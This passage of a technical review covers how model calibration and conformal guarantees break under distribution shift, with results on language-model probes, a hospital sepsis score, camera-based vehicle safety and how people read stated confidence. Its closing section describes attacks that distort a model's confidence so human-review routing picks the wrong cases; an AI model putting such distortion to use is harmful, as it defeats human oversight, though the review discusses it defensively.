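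For a single network, the most effective step was to add unrelated images to the data used for recalibration. The researchers added photographs of textures, equal to about a tenth of the ordinary images, even when the task was reading mammograms. Plain temperature scaling then did at least as well as a method designed for distribution shift. The textures presumably push the fitted temperature up, which lowers confidence on every image. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data often got worse. For ensembles, adding the textures often did harm.

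Lehmann and colleagues found the same trade-off in a stronger form. A Gaussian-process classifier, which averages over many possible classifiers instead of choosing one, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Temperature scaling, fitted on clear images, did not help the satellite-trained networks under moderate cloud (0.400 before and 0.403 after). Ensembles helped only partly, and for one network they raised ECE under the heaviest cloud. Each ensemble consisted of five small classifiers on top of the same fixed network. If that network represents a cloudy field as a clear one, all five receive the same misleading input, so this result is not evidence against ensembles of separately trained networks.

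### Language models on unfamiliar questions

In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes on language models' internal states to test how well they work beyond their training questions. Their score is 1 if the uncertainty estimates rank the answers as well as possible and 0 if they do no better than chance. The table gives results for short answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The right-hand column uses the probability of the whole answer, which needs no training.

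| Data used to train the probe | Probe | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| A range of other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| A range of datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The probe beat the simple probability only on its own dataset. On long answers its score fell from 0.32 to 0.12 or less, although the simple probability was no better than chance there. The drop was smaller when another language model marked the answers, so part of it depends on the marking method. Probes trained separately on each dataset still worked, which means the information was still in the model but the relationship between its internal states and correctness had changed.

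Methods that adjust confidence directly also vary in how well they stay calibrated when the data changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrates a model from agreement between its own answers, without labelled examples. When the language of the questions changed, its better version had an ECE of 0.08, against 0.14 for token probabilities. A second version, built on token probabilities, was well calibrated on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities when the type of mathematics problem changed.

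Training can improve a model's stated confidence on unfamiliar subjects if it targets both calibration and discrimination. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, reinforcement learning for correctness alone made ECE and the Brier score worse than the base model's on subjects outside the training data. Fine-tuning a model to state better-scaled confidence lowered both, but its confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. Further reinforcement learning that rewarded good confidence raised AUROC, which measures this separation, from 0.61 to above 0.71 with four of the five rewards.

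Results on very hard test sets need careful interpretation. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics and then tested them on SimpleQA, where every method was right only about 5% of the time, so the calibration and discrimination figures for that test are based on few right answers.

### What shift does to conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when the population changes, and can also lose it when an engineer changes how the model runs. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained weights fixed and varied only the sampling temperature and the numerical precision of the weights, which companies often reduce to save memory.

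One study tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro exam questions, using prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. When the settings matched those used for calibration, the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time. When the settings differed, they contained it 63.9% of the time on average and 50.8% in the worst case.

Changing a model's temperature after calibration can make its prediction sets miss correct answers. Suppose calibration at temperature 1 led to a rule that the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. If three answers have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the second has a probability of 0.24 and is included. At temperature 0.5, its probability drops to 0.12, so the rule leaves it out. If the second answer is correct, the set now misses it, even though the logits have not changed.

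The effect varied in size between models and datasets, and some changes of settings produced coverage above the target. One remedy is to calibrate separately under every setting that might occur and use the most cautious cutoff. This restores the coverage guarantee for each of those settings, but it makes the prediction sets larger and does not protect against a change in the questions.

### Groups hidden by the average

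A model can also be calibrated for a whole population and badly wrong for part of it. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an 80% chance of recovery. Of these, 900 belong to a majority group in which 84% recover, and 100 belong to a minority in which 44% do. In total 756 + 44 = 800 recover, so the model is calibrated overall, but it overstates the minority's chances by 36 percentage points. If the model is used at a hospital where the groups are equal in size, 64% of patients recover and the overall gap becomes 16 points. Uneven calibration between groups is one reason a shift in population can worsen overall calibration.

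Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it in *Multicalibration* (2018). For every group g and every forecast v, it requires that

|average of (y − v) among members of g who receive forecast v| ≤ α,

where y is the outcome as 1 or 0 and α is a small tolerance. Combinations with very few members are exempt.

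An algorithm can achieve this by repeatedly finding a group and a forecast value where the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is too large, then shifting those forecasts to close it. Correcting a gap of size d for a share w of the population lowers the Brier score by w × d². In the example, moving the minority's forecast from 0.80 to 0.44 lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.36² = 0.013. The Brier score cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. The corrected forecasts also stay calibrated if the mix of listed groups changes, as long as outcomes within each group stay the same.

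The main difficulty with this method is the amount of data it needs. With ten levels of confidence and about 100 labelled cases for each, a tester needs 1,000 cases from every group. If a group makes up 1% of patients, getting that many cases takes a random sample of about 100,000 patients. The developer also has to record who belongs to which group, which may be sensitive information. If the list of groups includes every group that a simple rule could define, finding one with a large calibration gap can be computationally hard. The method also doesn't protect groups that are left off the list.

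Rare cases in which an error does great harm are the hardest to check. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, a tester needs 299 such cases with no errors. A hospital may take years to see that many.

### A sepsis warning score

Many American hospitals used a model from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 reported by the developer. They also judged the model's calibration poor.

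The model flagged 18% of stays at the alert threshold studied, but it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it. Recalibration could not have caught the missed patients, because the model scored them lower than many patients without sepsis. Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Training on local data is a reasonable response to distribution shift, but each hospital then needs to test its own version.

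### Vehicles steered by camera

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) tried to predict from recent camera images whether a system would still be safe a set number of frames later. The systems were a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. They recalibrated the predicted chance of safety, then used conformal prediction to bound the remaining error.

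| | Racing car | Cart and pole | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bound on the calibration error | 0.092 | 0.041 | 0.063 |
| Share of errors within the bound | 96.2% | 96.1% | 98.5% |

The target was 95%, so the bounds held. For the racing car, a predicted 90% chance of safety corresponds to a range of about 81% to 99%. That range describes the average over many similar predictions, not the chance at any one moment. A controller that needs 99% safety could not rely on it.

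The researchers also split the calibration and test data at random from the same pool, so these figures do not show how well the system would do on a new track. A separate experiment suggests that it could do much worse. The experiment used the system's own forecasts of future images, which look different from real ones, to test the part that labels an image safe or unsafe. For the racing car, that part labelled 0.42% of unsafe scenes as safe on normal images and 52.78% on strongly shifted ones.

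Mao and colleagues reduced this error rate to 7.07% by adjusting the network on each new image so that it gave confident and consistent answers to several altered copies. The same adjustment helped less with the cart, where the rate fell from 21.51% to 16.72%. The method needs no labels, but it works by making the network more certain. The experiment measured how often the network was wrong, not its calibration error, so it doesn't show whether the adjusted network's confidence can be trusted.

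The method of Mao and colleagues fixes one error bound for each level of predicted safety, so the error range widens only if the prediction moves to a level with a larger bound. Mao and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar situation will widen the range and so alert the controller, but an overconfident network may keep predicting safety in that situation.

### How people read a model's confidence

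Even confidence estimates that stay accurate in real use protect people only if people interpret them correctly. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, showed people language models' answers along with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated accuracy, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' own probabilities did. Longer explanations increased trust without making people better at spotting errors.

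When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy more closely and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers had not changed, so some of the misplaced trust came from the wording.

The wording of a hedge also affects how much people rely on a system. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges, like the one in the title, made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects. Neither kind eliminated over-reliance. Raters also tend to mark hedged answers down during training, which makes this finding harder for developers to use.

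### Deliberate distortion

An attacker can also deliberately make a model's confidence misleading. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that very small changes to an image can distort a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. The classifier can become less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong. Monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal this, and a system that sends uncertain cases to a person would send the wrong ones. Attacks can also distort the confidence that language models state in words. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) found that common defences were largely ineffective or made matters worse.

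*Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) derives limits on how much an attacker can worsen an image classifier's calibration by making changes below a given size to its inputs. These limits do not cover larger changes, so a system that people have reason to deceive needs some checks that do not depend on its confidence, such as human review of a random sample of the cases it would otherwise accept.
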